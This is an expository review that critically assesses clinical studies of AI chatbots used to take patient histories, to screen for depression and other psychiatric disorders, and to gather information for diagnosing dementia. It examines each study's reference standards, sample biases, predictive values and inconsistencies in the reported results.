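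Patients who used the chatbot spent more time in total, with the chat and consultation together taking 6.65 minutes, compared with 4.41 minutes for the control group. Basu argues that the trial partly moved work from doctors to patients. Most patients might accept that, especially if they would otherwise spend those minutes in a waiting room, but the chatbot does not save everyone time.

The length of a visit doesn't show whether the care was good. Suppose a specialist normally spends a minute asking a patient with chest pain where it hurts and when it started. If the chatbot's report already contains the correct answers, the specialist can skip those questions without losing anything. But if the patient would also have used that minute to mention breathlessness, which the chatbot hadn't asked about, the shorter visit would be worse.

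Patients' higher ratings suggest that they did not feel rushed, but the ratings don't measure whether the doctor made the right diagnosis. Basu points out that the trial did not check diagnoses against an independent standard, or measure repeat visits, the time to a correct diagnosis, or harm to patients. A hospital that saved a minute per visit but had to see more people again the following week might gain nothing.

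Tao and colleagues also report that doctors in the trial saw more patients per shift than similar doctors outside it (28.5 compared with 24.8). Patients waited about as long in both groups. This comparison was not randomised, and doctors who agreed to take part may already have worked faster.

The time saving may not carry over to other health systems. At these hospitals, consultations took less than five minutes even without PreA. Basu cites a review of 67 countries in which the average consultation ranged from under 1 minute to more than 22. A doctor with 20 minutes might use the time saved to discuss treatment, which could make the visit better but no shorter.

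The researchers also claim that PreA's reports were better than the specialists' notes. Reviewers gave the reports 4.49 out of 5 for diagnosis and the notes 2.49, with similar gaps for history and tests. But the comparison included only cases where the report and the note agreed or the note was blank. It counted blank notes against the doctors and left out disagreements, where PreA was most likely to be wrong. A busy specialist's note also has a different purpose from a report written for someone who has never met the patient.

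### Systems already in use

Some telehealth services already use software to interview patients before a doctor joins. Brodeur and colleagues cite a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of a virtual urgent care system that combines several statistical models with fixed rules, much like the older engines that calculate probabilities. Clinicians review the transcripts, and patients get prescriptions only after a physician's review.

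Zeltzer and colleagues compared the system's first recommendations with the doctors' final ones in visits that had already taken place. They concluded that its diagnoses and plans could be useful for intake. Such a study includes ordinary patients who did not know their visits would be used in a comparison. But when the software and the doctor disagree, the record may not show which was right, because the doctor decided the treatment.

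Supervision makes these systems expensive. In Boston, a doctor had to watch the whole chat and speak to the patient afterwards. For most visits, this would take more of a doctor's time than the chat saved. Alan requires a physician to rate each reply from its chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes. This costs less, but a patient could read a wrong answer and act on it before the doctor sees it.

Another approach is for the chatbot to take the patient's history but give its diagnoses and plan only to a supervising doctor. AMIE worked this way in an earlier simulated study, and Brodeur and colleagues report that it did better at this than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care doctors. If the Boston version had worked this way, the patient who became anxious about cancer would have heard about it only from a doctor, if at all.

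### What a summary leaves out

Information may not reach the doctor because the chatbot never asked about it, the patient didn't mention it, or the chatbot left it out of the summary. The Boston raters judged the transcripts favourably overall, but found the family history inadequate in four of the 98 cases, past illnesses in two and medicines in one. The gaps about medicines and past illnesses could matter most, since a doctor who trusts the history may not ask about them again.

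The raters scored the conversation, the diagnoses and the plan, but not the summary that AMIE wrote for the doctor. The Boston doctors also received the full transcript, so they could check the summary against it. PreA's readers spent about 15 seconds on a report, too little time to check it against anything. Basu argues that future trials should count how often a report omits an important finding or includes an unsupported one.

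A good summary also has to distinguish symptoms the patient denied from symptoms the chatbot never asked about. If it doesn't mention chest pain, the doctor may assume the patient has none. A line such as "not asked: chest pain, weight loss" would be easy to add to AMIE's summary, because AMIE already keeps a list of missing information.

### Does the report steer the doctor?

A list of diagnoses may help a doctor by including something they hadn't considered, but it may also make them stop looking for other possibilities. In Boston, a doctor who simply accepted AMIE's first suggestion would have missed the final diagnosis in 43 of 98 patients. AMIE's stated confidence would not have helped the doctor spot these errors, because it was unrelated to whether AMIE was right.

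The doctors evidently did not just accept the list, because in ten cases the final diagnosis was not on it. Either someone had considered other diagnoses or a later test had suggested one. But doctors said that AMIE had possibly changed their behaviour in more than half of the visits where they had read its output, and the study did not establish whether those changes were improvements.

Tao and colleagues looked for this kind of influence in the specialists' notes. They trained a program to tell whether a note came from a visit with PreA or without it, and its predictions were close to random. They also found no significant difference in the recorded history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They take this as evidence that doctors did not adopt PreA's assessments without thinking.

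Basu considers this weak evidence, and there are good reasons to agree. If PreA had changed the diagnosis of one patient in 20, the other 19 notes would look normal and the program would have had little to detect. Doctors could not copy the report's text, so an idea from PreA might not have changed how their notes sounded. And of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for decisions, 63 named its suggested diagnoses as one of its most valuable features, so the suggestions probably affected some of their decisions.

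PreA's reports and the doctors' notes agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases. The notes contradicted the reports on history, diagnosis or tests in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, and in the rest the information was missing from the notes. But the doctors had read the reports first, so agreement could mean that PreA was right, that its report had influenced the doctors, or both. The accuracy figures from Boston have the same weakness.

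Researchers could separate these explanations by changing when doctors see the chatbot's list. Every doctor would receive the patient's history, but half would have to record their own diagnosis before seeing the list. If the doctors who saw the list from the start agreed with it more often than the other half did, but weren't correct more often, the list would be changing their diagnoses without improving them.

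## Can a conversation screen for depression and other psychiatric disorders?

A chatbot can ask the questions of a depression questionnaire in conversation and arrive at nearly the same score as the form. In one small study, a chatbot also picked out most of the people whom a psychiatrist had diagnosed with depression. How well chatbots detect undiagnosed disorders is much less certain, because most studies recruited volunteers or people already diagnosed, and few compared the result with a careful clinical interview.

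### Asking a questionnaire in conversation

The simplest screening chatbots work through an existing questionnaire. Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot*, describe one that runs on GPT-4o and asks the PHQ-9 by text or voice:

1. HopeBot chats with the person for up to 20 turns to put them at ease.
2. It asks the nine questions in their usual order.
3. GPT-4o matches each reply to one of the form's four answers, which run from "not at all" to "nearly every day". If the reply is vague, such as "maybe sometimes?", it asks again and offers the standard options.
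4. An ordinary program converts the answers into points and adds them up, so the LLM can't make a mistake in the arithmetic.
5. HopeBot explains the total and suggests where to get help.

The ninth question is about thoughts of death or self-harm, so even a routine screening chatbot has to be ready for a crisis.

Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models*, left more of the assessment to the model. Their chatbot, also built on GPT-4o, turns a seven-item version of the Beck Depression Inventory into open questions. On self-blame, it asks whether the person has become more self-critical, whether they blame themselves for their shortcomings, and whether they worry that bad events are their fault. GPT-4o then converts the three replies into one score, from 0 for no self-blame to 3 for blaming oneself for anything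 bad that happens. The model therefore picks the score, instead of the person choosing the statement that fits them best, as they would on paper. If the model misunderstands a reply, the person may never notice.

### Matching an open interview to diagnostic criteria

An open interview starts with how the person has been feeling and can screen for several disorders. *Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health* (Sikström, Boehme and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI interviewer called Alba, which follows DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis. Alba asks open questions until it has a likely diagnosis, then goes through the criteria for that diagnosis one at a time. The model then estimates how likely the person is to have each of nine disorders, and an estimate of 50% or more counts as a positive result.

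A DSM-5 diagnosis of depression requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. The PHQ-9 questionnaire covers the same nine symptoms. An interviewer can also find out whether a drug or a physical illness might explain the symptoms, and whether the person has ever had a manic episode. A past manic episode would suggest bipolar disorder, in which taking antidepressants alone can trigger another.

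*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes PsyCIDRA, a research system with no set sequence of questions. One LLM agent conducts the interview, keeps private notes and looks up disorders in ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. A second agent reads the transcript and lists the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, and what evidence is missing. It can decline to suggest any diagnosis.

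### Estimating severity from words and voice

Other systems estimate how depressed someone is from the way they talk, without scoring their answers to set questions. *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model* (Lee, Han and Woo, 2026) used an LLM to pick out features linked to depression from interview transcripts. A simple statistical model then weighted these features to predict the person's score on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the question on self-harm. The predictions were off by an average of 2.91 points on a scale from 0 to 24. An error of that size could move someone from 8 to 11, past the usual cut-off of 10.

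Systems that use the voice typically turn the recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how pitch and loudness change over time. From recordings of people with known depression scores, a neural network learns which patterns of tempo, rhythm and pausing go with depression. A camera could add facial expressions in a similar way. However, *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (Arias de la Torre, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies of depression screening, all of which used only text, speech or both.

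A transcript leaves out much of what a clinician would see and hear. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* compared ten LLMs with 108 early-career clinicians at rating 100 psychiatric signs and symptoms in three simulated interviews. The LLMs worked from transcripts, while the clinicians watched video recordings. GPT-5.1 was more accurate than about 64% of the clinicians. It scored 0.81 for the patient with depression and 0.60 for the one with schizophrenia, where the clinicians averaged 0.79 and 0.58. The models more often rated a sign as impossible to assess, while the clinicians tended to see symptoms that weren't there.

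A chatbot can also get the total score right while misjudging individual symptoms. In *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic*, three senior mental health experts created and played ten simulated patients with depression, and ChatGPT-4o scored the interviews on the 21-item Hamilton scale. Its totals agreed closely with the reference scores, but its item scores matched perfectly on only two items, compared with 11 for the experts. It tended to overrate insomnia.

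### What counts as the right answer

The strongest reference standard for a screening tool is a structured interview by a trained clinician, who asks set questions about each disorder and can check what the person means. These interviews take time and expertise, so researchers often use a less demanding standard.

| Tool | Model | Participants | Reference standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopeBot | GPT-4o | 132 adults in the UK and China | The PHQ-9 form they had just filled in |
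| Beck-scale chatbot | GPT-4o | 115 people at a Chinese consultation centre | Diagnosis by the psychiatrist on duty |
| Alba | GPT-4 Turbo | 303 people from an online research platform | Diagnoses that participants said clinicians had given them |
| PsyCIDRA | GPT-5.6 Terra | 101 volunteers in Iran | Two psychologists' reading of the chatbot's transcript |
| Aiberry | A model trained on interviews conducted by people | 393 adults recruited on social media | A depression form they filled in themselves |

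Agreement with a questionnaire is weaker evidence than agreement with a clinician, because the questionnaire is sometimes wrong. Guo and colleagues cite research in which the PHQ-9, with a cut-off of 10, correctly identified 77% to 88% of people with depression and 85% to 94% of those without it. A chatbot that reproduced PHQ-9 scores perfectly would make the same mistakes. For example, someone who is exhausted because of an underactive thyroid might score high on both.

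HopeBot's scores closely matched the form's. They were identical for 45% of participants, and the median difference was one point. But HopeBot placed 28% of participants in a neighbouring severity category, such as moderate instead of mild. All participants had filled in the form earlier in the same session, so the scores may agree partly because people remembered their answers.

### What has changed since the 2020 review

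Pacheco-Lorenzo, Valladares-Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed the field before LLM chatbots were common, in *Smart conversational agents for the detection of neuropsychiatric disorders* (2021). Out of 2,356 references, they found only 17 relevant articles, which covered nine conversational agents. Seven articles were about depression, seven were about disorders of memory and thinking, and three were about other conditions. Researchers had usually compared the agent with an established test, but had rarely checked whether it gave consistent results or whether people were willing to use it.

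LLMs have since made open interviews possible, and researchers now regularly ask participants what they thought of them. Consistency still gets little attention. The studies of HopeBot, Alba, PsyCIDRA and the Beck-scale chatbot used only one conversation per person, so they can't show whether that person would get the same result a day later.

The reference standards are often weak. Nine of the ten studies that Arias de la Torre and colleagues reviewed used the PHQ-8 or PHQ-9. The reviewers conclude that language-based AI performs about as well as the PHQ-9, but a study that uses the PHQ-9 as its reference standard can't show that. The only study in the review that used a structured diagnostic interview, a Chinese study of speech, reported an AUC of 0.87.

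Many of these systems also had little testing on new people. Five of the ten studies used the same collection of American research interviews or an extension of it. According to the review's text, eight studies tested their model only on data from the source it was trained on, though the summary table suggests six. One of these studies reported the highest AUC, 0.99.

### Alba and the nine disorders

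Sikström and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Of the 303 who completed Alba's interview, 248 said they had at least one of the nine disorders and 55 said they had none. The participants had also filled in a standard rating scale for each disorder.

Nobody checked the diagnoses in the Alba study, although a Lund University press release, published by Neuroscience News as *AI Interviews Outperform Standard Mental Health Rating Scales*, describes them as confirmed. By the study's main measure, Alba did better than the rating scales on six of nine disorders, equally well on ADHD and substance use disorder, and worse on generalised anxiety disorder. The press release reports that Alba beat the scales on eight. Sikström, who led the study, founded the company that sells Alba.

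These are the published figures for five of the disorders:

| Disorder | Alba: sensitivity / specificity | Rating scale: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 74% / 45% | 66% / 43% |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 63% / 39% | 66% / 47% |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 75% / 72% | 69% / 60% |
| Bipolar disorder | 79% / 78% | 68% / 64% |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 89% / 88% | 57% / 52% |

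Alba flagged anxiety in 63% of the people who had reported it and in 61% of those who hadn't, which is barely better than guessing. Sikström and colleagues suggest that Alba may have missed depression and anxiety when another disorder dominated the interview. This is a risk whenever an interviewer settles on one likely diagnosis and then looks for evidence of it. Such a focus could explain the missed cases, but not why Alba flagged anxiety in so many people without the diagnosis.

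The published results are also inconsistent. The study's main measure was Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The reported kappa for Alba on obsessive-compulsive disorder is 0.89. But with the reported sensitivity of 89% and specificity of 88%, kappa could not exceed about 0.77 in any sample, and with 32 cases among 303 people it would be about 0.55. According to the results section, Alba and the scales did not differ significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, yet the discussion describes an advantage for Alba on four disorders, including depression.

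The comparison may also have favoured Alba because the rating scales mostly cover current symptoms. Someone whose depression is controlled by treatment can score low on them even though the diagnosis still stands, but that person could tell Alba about their history or even name their diagnosis. Sikström and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out in a few cases.

They also say Alba has the advantage of separating disorders more clearly. The correlation between depression and anxiety scores was 0.79 on the rating scales and 0.23 with Alba, compared with 0.44 between the reported diagnoses. The scales probably overestimate how often the two disorders occur together, but Alba seems to underestimate it. *Emerging information technologies across the autism service and prevention continuum*, an independent review, calls results of this kind early and in need of replication.

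### PsyCIDRA and unnecessary diagnoses

Mohammadi and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to an interview with PsyCIDRA or with a simpler system that ran on the same model with basic instructions. Two psychologists read each transcript, without knowing which system had conducted the interview, and decided whether it supported a diagnosis. PsyCIDRA's conclusion matched theirs in 39 of 49 cases (79.6%) and the simpler system's did in 34 of 52 (65.4%), a difference that could be due to chance.

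The researchers then gave all 101 transcripts to both systems' diagnostic components. The psychologists had found no support for a diagnosis in 58 of them, but the simpler component suggested one in 31 of those 58, and PsyCIDRA's did so in 19. People who ask a general chatbot whether they have a disorder may face a similar risk of an unsupported diagnosis, since they are unlikely to give it detailed instructions about when to withhold one.

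The psychologists could judge only what the chatbot had asked about. If it never asked about mania, the psychologists and the diagnostic component could both diagnose depression and be wrong. The psychologists rated PsyCIDRA's diagnostic questioning slightly lower than the simpler system's (3.53 against 3.68 out of 5) but preferred PsyCIDRA's rapport with the participants.

### Aiberry's spoken interview

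Weisenburger, Mullarkey and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational assessment using artificial intelligence is as clinically useful as depression scales*, tested an app that asks questions aloud and predicts a depression score from the spoken answers. The predictions correlated at 0.73 with the participants' own scores on a form, which means the predictions accounted for roughly half of the variation in those scores.

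When the two scores differed meaningfully, clinicians chose the one they preferred without knowing which was the app's. The study's main result is that 90% of the app's predictions agreed with either the form or the clinicians, so a prediction had two ways to count as correct. Clinicians did not review cases in which the app and the form agreed, so if someone hid their depression on both, the app's prediction would still count as correct.

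### The Beck-scale chatbot

Jin and colleagues had a better reference standard because a psychiatrist had diagnosed each participant at a university consultation centre in Zhengzhou, though in routine practice rather than through a structured research interview. Between July 2024 and January 2025, 115 people completed both the chatbot's questions and the PHQ-9, and 28 of them had depression. The staff who ran the session did not know the diagnoses.

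The chatbot's AUC was 0.953, compared with 0.859 for the PHQ-9. With a cut-off of 3, it flagged 25 of the 28 people with depression (89.3%) and 10 of the 87 without it (11.5%). Because only 28 people had depression, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 73% to 96%.

The researchers picked the cut-off that worked best on these 115 people, which tends to make a test look better than it will on a new group. With the scale's usual cut-off of 4, the chatbot would have flagged 22 of the 28. The researchers chose the PHQ-9's cut-off in the same way, so the method doesn't explain the difference between the chatbot and the PHQ-9.

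But the PHQ-9 did unusually badly in this study. Its best cut-off was 5, and with a cut-off of 9 it found only a quarter of the people with depression. The usual cut-off of 10 could not have found more. The chatbot did better than the PHQ-9 here, but it might have no advantage where the questionnaire works well.

Very small studies can make a chatbot look even more accurate. In a 2024 pilot of the same chatbot, Jin, Bi and colleagues reported a perfect AUC of 1.00 in 20 people, five of whom had depression. They warned that this probably overstated the chatbot's performance.

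### Why known patients are easier to find

A study that recruits people with a diagnosis leaves out the people screening is supposed to find, those whose illness is mild or unusual enough that no doctor has noticed it. Diagnosed people have also talked about their symptoms before and may describe them in a doctor's words. Someone who has only noticed headaches and bad sleep gives a chatbot less information.

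A chatbot's false-positive rate also depends on which people without depression it is tested on. Suppose it wrongly flags as depressed 5% of people with no disorder and 50% of people with an anxiety disorder but no depression. Its false-positive rate will be 5% in a study that compares depressed patients only with healthy people, but 14% at a clinic where one in five of the people without depression has an anxiety disorder.

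The Zhengzhou study excluded people whose main diagnosis was a mental disorder other than depression, which probably made the chatbot's task easier. It also excluded 12 people with severe depression for safety reasons, which may have made the task harder because severe depression is usually easier to recognise.

The PHQ-9's accuracy can vary greatly with the sample. In Zhengzhou, it correctly ruled out depression in 99% of people without it, at a cut-off of 9. Among Alba's participants, many of whom had other disorders, it did so in only 43%, at a cut-off of 10. The reference standards also differed, so the mix of people can't explain the whole gap, but a chatbot's accuracy could vary just as much between settings.

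### How many flagged people have depression?

The share of flagged people who really have the disorder, called the positive predictive value, falls as the disorder becomes rarer. This is what would happen if the Beck-scale chatbot screened 1,000 people with the sensitivity and false-positive rate it had in Zhengzhou:

| Share who have depression | Flagged, with depression | Flagged, without depression | Positive predictive value |
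|---|---|---|---|
| 24.3%, as in the study | 217 | 87 | 71% |
| 10% | 89 | 104 | 46% |
| 2% | 18 | 113 | 14% |

A clinic where 10% of patients have depression would need to assess 193 people to find 89 cases. If an employer or website screened a group in which 2% have depression, six out of seven people flagged would not have it. Some might have another problem that needs help, but others would worry for no reason and take up appointments.

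Raising the cut-off from 3 to 4 would reduce false alarms. At 10% prevalence, the positive predictive value would rise to 79%, but the chatbot would miss 21 of the 100 people with depression instead of 11. At 2% prevalence, the predictive value would rise to 41%. The 41% estimate is uncertain because it is based on only two false alarms among the 87 people in Zhengzhou who didn't have depression. Three more false alarms would have lowered it to 22%.

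### Telling a machine

*Developing, Implementing, and Evaluating an Artificial Intelligence–Guided Mental Health Resource Navigation Chatbot* cites research suggesting that patients are more comfortable disclosing sensitive health information to a computer than to a person. HopeBot's users rated it 8.4 out of 10 on average for letting them express feelings without judgement, and often mentioned anonymity as a reason. A few were uncomfortable giving an AI system private information.

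This comfort did not lead people to report more symptoms. HopeBot's average scores were almost identical to the form's. A form can't judge anyone either, so the comparison doesn't show what the same people would have told a doctor. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a chatbot or a clinician and check their answers against other information.

A chatbot's empathy and its users' trust also don't show that its assessments are accurate. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 LLMs with clinicians in simulated psychiatric consultations. The best LLMs expressed more empathy than the clinicians (2.16 against 1.22), but the clinicians outscored the strongest medical LLM by an average of 37 percentage points on objective measures of clinical competence. Of 75 HopeBot users who explained which of their two scores they trusted more, 53 chose the chatbot's, often because it had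 guided them through the questions.

### Different groups and languages

A screening tool can be accurate on average but miss depression more often in one group than in another. Weisenburger and colleagues found no difference in Aiberry's performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity, but their participants all spoke English, had a good internet connection and had chosen to try the app. Most researchers haven't checked for such differences. Only one of the ten studies that Arias de la Torre and colleagues reviewed reported results separately for men and women, and it found almost no difference.

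The samples also leave out many of the people a clinic would screen. Nearly nine in ten HopeBot participants had a university degree, and three-quarters were under 45. Participants in Zhengzhou were 28 years old on average and mostly lived in cities.

Language can affect both the conversation and the scoring. HopeBot's scores matched the form slightly less well in China than in the United Kingdom. One speech model in the review did better in Mandarin than in English, but the recordings in each language came from different studies, so language may not be the reason. Pauses, pitch and speed vary between languages and accents, so a model trained on one group could misclassify another group's ordinary way of speaking as a symptom.

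Translating the questions may not be enough, because people describe distress differently across cultures. *Design and Evaluation of a Culturally Adapted Multimodal Virtual Agent for PTSD* (2026) describes an Arabic-language agent for military health care. Pilot participants found its manner respectful and were comfortable observing the conversation. That is encouraging about the design, but they were watching a demonstration, which is very different from telling a machine about their own trauma.

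### Does screening lead to care?

Detecting depression helps patients only if they are then treated. Dahne, Wahlquist and colleagues report in *A Digital Depression Treatment Program for Adults Treated in Primary Care* that more than two-thirds of American adults who screen positive in primary care receive no treatment. If that applied to the clinic with 100 depressed patients, fewer than 30 of the 89 flagged by the chatbot would be treated.

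In *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues (2023) analysed the records of 64,862 patients who sought help from nine NHS talking therapy services in England between November 2021 and August 2022. A third of them had referred themselves through Limbic Access, a chatbot on the services' websites. It collects answers to the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and an anxiety questionnaire, along with other details, and sends them to the clinician before the first assessment. The data predate ChatGPT, and several of the researchers worked for Limbic, which sells the chatbot.

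| Outcome | Limbic Access | Other referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Length of clinical assessment | 41.6 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
| Wait for assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days |
| Wait for treatment | 75.6 days | 80.6 days |
| Dropped out | 21.9% | 26.7% |
| Recovered by the end of treatment | 58.0% | 27.4% |

The shorter assessments are plausible, since clinicians already had some of the answers. It is much harder to believe that a referral chatbot doubled the recovery rate, because patients chose how to refer themselves or came through a doctor, and those who used the chatbot had milder problems on average. The researchers adjusted for severity, but only by the level of treatment each patient received, and had no demographic details for the comparison group.

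The study's figures suggest that the groups differed in other ways. A few chatbot users skipped the clinical questions, so their clinicians got little of the extra information. These users still had a recovery rate of 46.9%, compared with 58.7% for chatbot users who answered the questions and 27.4% for other referrals. The extra information could therefore account for less than half of the gap between chatbot users and other referrals. This estimate is uncertain because only 153 of the patients who skipped the questions finished treatment.

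Rollwage and colleagues argue against this explanation by citing another study, in which services that adopted the chatbot had better recovery rates than similar services that didn't. This comparison is fairer, but the study was not a randomised trial either, and the services that adopted the chatbot may also have been improving in other ways.

Limbic's users had also already decided to seek therapy, so the results don't show what would happen if a clinic screened everyone in its waiting room. The more recent studies of HopeBot, Alba, PsyCIDRA and the Beck-scale chatbot didn't test this either, because none followed people into treatment. Jin and colleagues propose using their chatbot in waiting rooms, with set rules for referral, and measuring how it affects clinicians' decisions and workload. Mohammadi and colleagues caution that their results do not show PsyCIDRA is ready for use in clinics,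 even under supervision.

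## Can a conversation detect dementia, autism or a language disorder?

A chatbot can collect much of the history that a dementia specialist needs, but the evidence that it can detect dementia is much weaker. In a 2026 study, software that listened to ordinary doctor's appointments missed about a third of the people with cognitive impairment and wrongly flagged more than a third of the others. There is even less evidence on autism and language disorders. When researchers asked chatbots to diagnose people from transcripts, the chatbots mostly did worse than a program that gave everyone the same answer.

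### What people say and how they say it

A conversation provides two kinds of evidence. The first is what people say, for example that a man keeps asking the same question or has stopped paying his bills. People with dementia often don't notice such changes, so specialists also question an informant, someone who knows the patient well. Family members are often the first to notice a problem, according to *Automatic Analysis Of Informant-based Collateral Information For Dementia Detection*, but clinics collect their accounts inconsistently.

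Doctors diagnose dementia when a decline in memory or thinking interferes with everyday activities. If the person has declined but still manages on their own, the usual diagnosis is mild cognitive impairment.

The second kind of evidence is the way a person speaks. In a storytelling test that Mass General Brigham describes, people with early-onset Alzheimer's disease left out key details, used fewer names, chose shorter and more common words, and paused more often. Aphasia, a loss of language usually caused by a stroke, also makes people search for words and repeat themselves. Some autistic people repeat phrases or speak unusually formally. These signs overlap, and healthy people show many of them too.

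### Turning speech into a score

In this invented example, a clinician asks a 74-year-old man what he did on Sunday. His answer takes 20 seconds, 6 of them silent:

> "We went to the, um, the place by the water. My daughter came, and the, the little one. We had the, um, the thing with fish. It was nice."

A simple statistical model multiplies each feature of his speech by a weight, which it has learned from recordings of people with and without a diagnosis. The weights here are also invented:

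| Feature | In the sample | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | – | – | −3.0 |
| Share of the time that is silent | 0.30 | 4 | +1.2 |
| "Um" and repeated words | 5 | 0.2 | +1.0 |
| Vague terms ("place", "little one", "thing") | 3 | 0.4 | +1.2 |
| Names of people and places | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.4 |

The formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.4) converts the total into a 60% probability of impairment. If he had named the town and his granddaughter instead of saying "the place by the water" and "the little one", the total would have been −1.4 and the probability 20%.

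A program could instead score the content of the conversation. Suppose the man's wife adds that he asked her three times on the way home where they had been, and that she took over the bills in spring. The program could record memory problems and difficulty with money as present, then apply a rule that the two together suggest dementia. *DiAbot* similarly uses an LLM for the conversation and a decision tree for the dementia rating. A doctor can check the content by asking the wife about the bills, but checking what a pause means is much harder.

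### The Emory interviewer

In *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Detection of Alzheimer's Disease*, Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested a voice agent that collects only the first kind of evidence. They built it at Emory University using Claude 3.5. It follows a script of about 30 topics, such as memory, language, falls and changes in empathy. Each topic starts with a main question, followed by three or four more specific ones, such as whether the patient misplaces things. The agent allows up to 5 seconds of silence before it speaks, or 10 for harder questions, because people with cognitive impairment may need time to remember.

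The study included 30 adults with suspected dementia, aged 72 on average. Eighteen brought an informant, who sat beside them at the laptop. A specialist who didn't know what the participants had told the agent then interviewed them, the same day or up to three months later.

The researchers could compare 25 pairs of interviews (24 according to the paper's abstract). They labelled 35 possible symptoms in each transcript:

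| Label | Agent's interviews | Specialists' interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 208 | 171 |
| Absent | 371 | 134 |
| Unclear | 83 | 73 |
| Not discussed | 192 | 478 |
| Past problem, or no answer | 21 | 19 |

The agent covered more symptoms partly because it took longer, with a median of 46 minutes compared with 25 for the specialists' history-taking. Specialists also skip questions they don't expect to affect the diagnosis, and Breithaupt and colleagues acknowledge that skipping them may have been right.

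When the two transcripts disagreed, the researchers read both and decided whether the patient had the symptom. By this standard, the agent's interviews had a sensitivity of 83.5% and a specificity of 100%, meaning that no patient told the agent about a symptom that the researchers then judged to be absent. The specificity is less impressive than it sounds because the agent's own transcript was part of the reference standard, so a symptom that a patient mentioned to the agent but denied to the specialist could still count as present. *A Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer’s Disease and Related Dementias*, by Breithaupt, Nelson and colleagues, reports a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 91% for 25 patients when the specialist's interview alone was the benchmark.

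The agent's sensitivity ranged from 40% to 100% across the 18 symptoms with at least five usable cases. Most of these estimates had confidence intervals more than 40 percentage points wide, so it's unclear from the study which symptoms the agent detects well. A specialist would need to know that before skipping questions about a symptom the agent had recorded as "absent".

Some symptoms are hard for any interviewer to identify. A patient may deny having hallucinations but later describe one in detail, because they don't recognise it as a hallucination.

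### What went wrong in the interviews

Eleven of the 30 interviews ended early. In seven, the agent misinterpreted something in the conversation as a request to stop. Two patients gave up after more than an hour, and staff ended the other two interviews because the patients had to leave for their appointments.

The researchers also compared two ways of giving the agent its script. Half the patients talked to a version that received all the topics at once. This version often asked several questions together. In one case, it asked whether the patient had noticed any change in empathy and then immediately whether they were more open to scams, so a "no" could have answered either question.

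The other version received one topic at a time. It asked better follow-up questions and had a higher sensitivity (87.6% against 78.7%), although the confidence intervals overlapped. But it had to produce a fixed phrase to move to the next topic, so it got stuck when it failed to produce the phrase and skipped topics when it produced it too often.

Some informants also agreed with the patient's account in front of the agent, then contradicted it when they talked to the specialist. A few told staff they hadn't wanted to upset the patient in an interview that nobody would use for treatment. The researchers plan to interview patients and informants separately by phone. That should help informants speak freely, but patients will lose the on-screen signal that shows when the agent is listening.

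### Why collecting symptoms differs from screening

Everyone in the Emory study was already a patient at a specialist clinic, and there was no healthy comparison group, so the 83.5% is the share of symptoms the agent detected, not the share of people with dementia it identified. The agent isn't designed to classify people. It produces "no diagnosis, score, or recommendation", according to the slides for *Towards Conversational Patient History-Taking* (Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues, 2026).

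Screening and diagnosis need different information. A screening test only has to separate people who may be impaired from those who probably aren't. A specialist making a diagnosis has to find the cause, which can depend on details that wouldn't change a screening result. For example, memory problems together with visual hallucinations and a tremor point towards dementia with Lewy bodies rather than Alzheimer's disease alone.

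If the agent forgets to ask about falls, the specialist can still ask, but someone wrongly cleared by a screening tool may never see a specialist. Every positive screening result, right or wrong, also adds someone to a waiting list, and Breithaupt and colleagues say the wait is often longer than a year in the United States. A good history from the agent could shorten the appointment, but the study couldn't test this because it didn't give the specialists the agent's transcripts.

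### LUMEN and the informant's account

LUMEN, a prototype from Newcastle University in England, is designed to interview a patient's carer before the patient attends a memory clinic. A nurse usually gathers this information at the first appointment, which takes about two hours, according to the Health Research Authority's *LUMEN Clinical Feasibility and Qualitative Assessment*.

In *LUMEN*, Tang, Robertson and colleagues (2025) reported the first results, from 16 conversations in which clinicians played carers. The system had an AUC of 0.89 for telling dementia from normal cognition, but only 0.66 for identifying the type of dementia, and it did poorly on Lewy body dementia.

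In *Automating collateral histories in dementia*, Harrison, Robertson and colleagues (2026) describe a newer version that uses the open model Qwen3-30B to turn interviews into structured summaries. Fixed rules then assign each summary to one of six categories. The average AUC was 0.95. It was 1.00 for Alzheimer's disease and vascular dementia but 0.77 for mild cognitive impairment, the category most relevant to early detection.

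All 54 conversations in this test came from six written cases, one per category, and GPT-4 generated half of the conversations. A perfect score for Alzheimer's disease therefore means the system recognised different versions of one invented patient. Real carers forget dates, disagree with their relatives and describe people who have two diseases. Harrison and colleagues state that their findings do not show how well the system would diagnose real patients.

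The researchers have also designed a study with real carers, and Clinical Trials Finder lists North Tyneside General Hospital as its location. The carers are to use LUMEN after a routine clinic appointment, and the main aim is to learn whether they find it usable and acceptable.

### Listening to ordinary appointments

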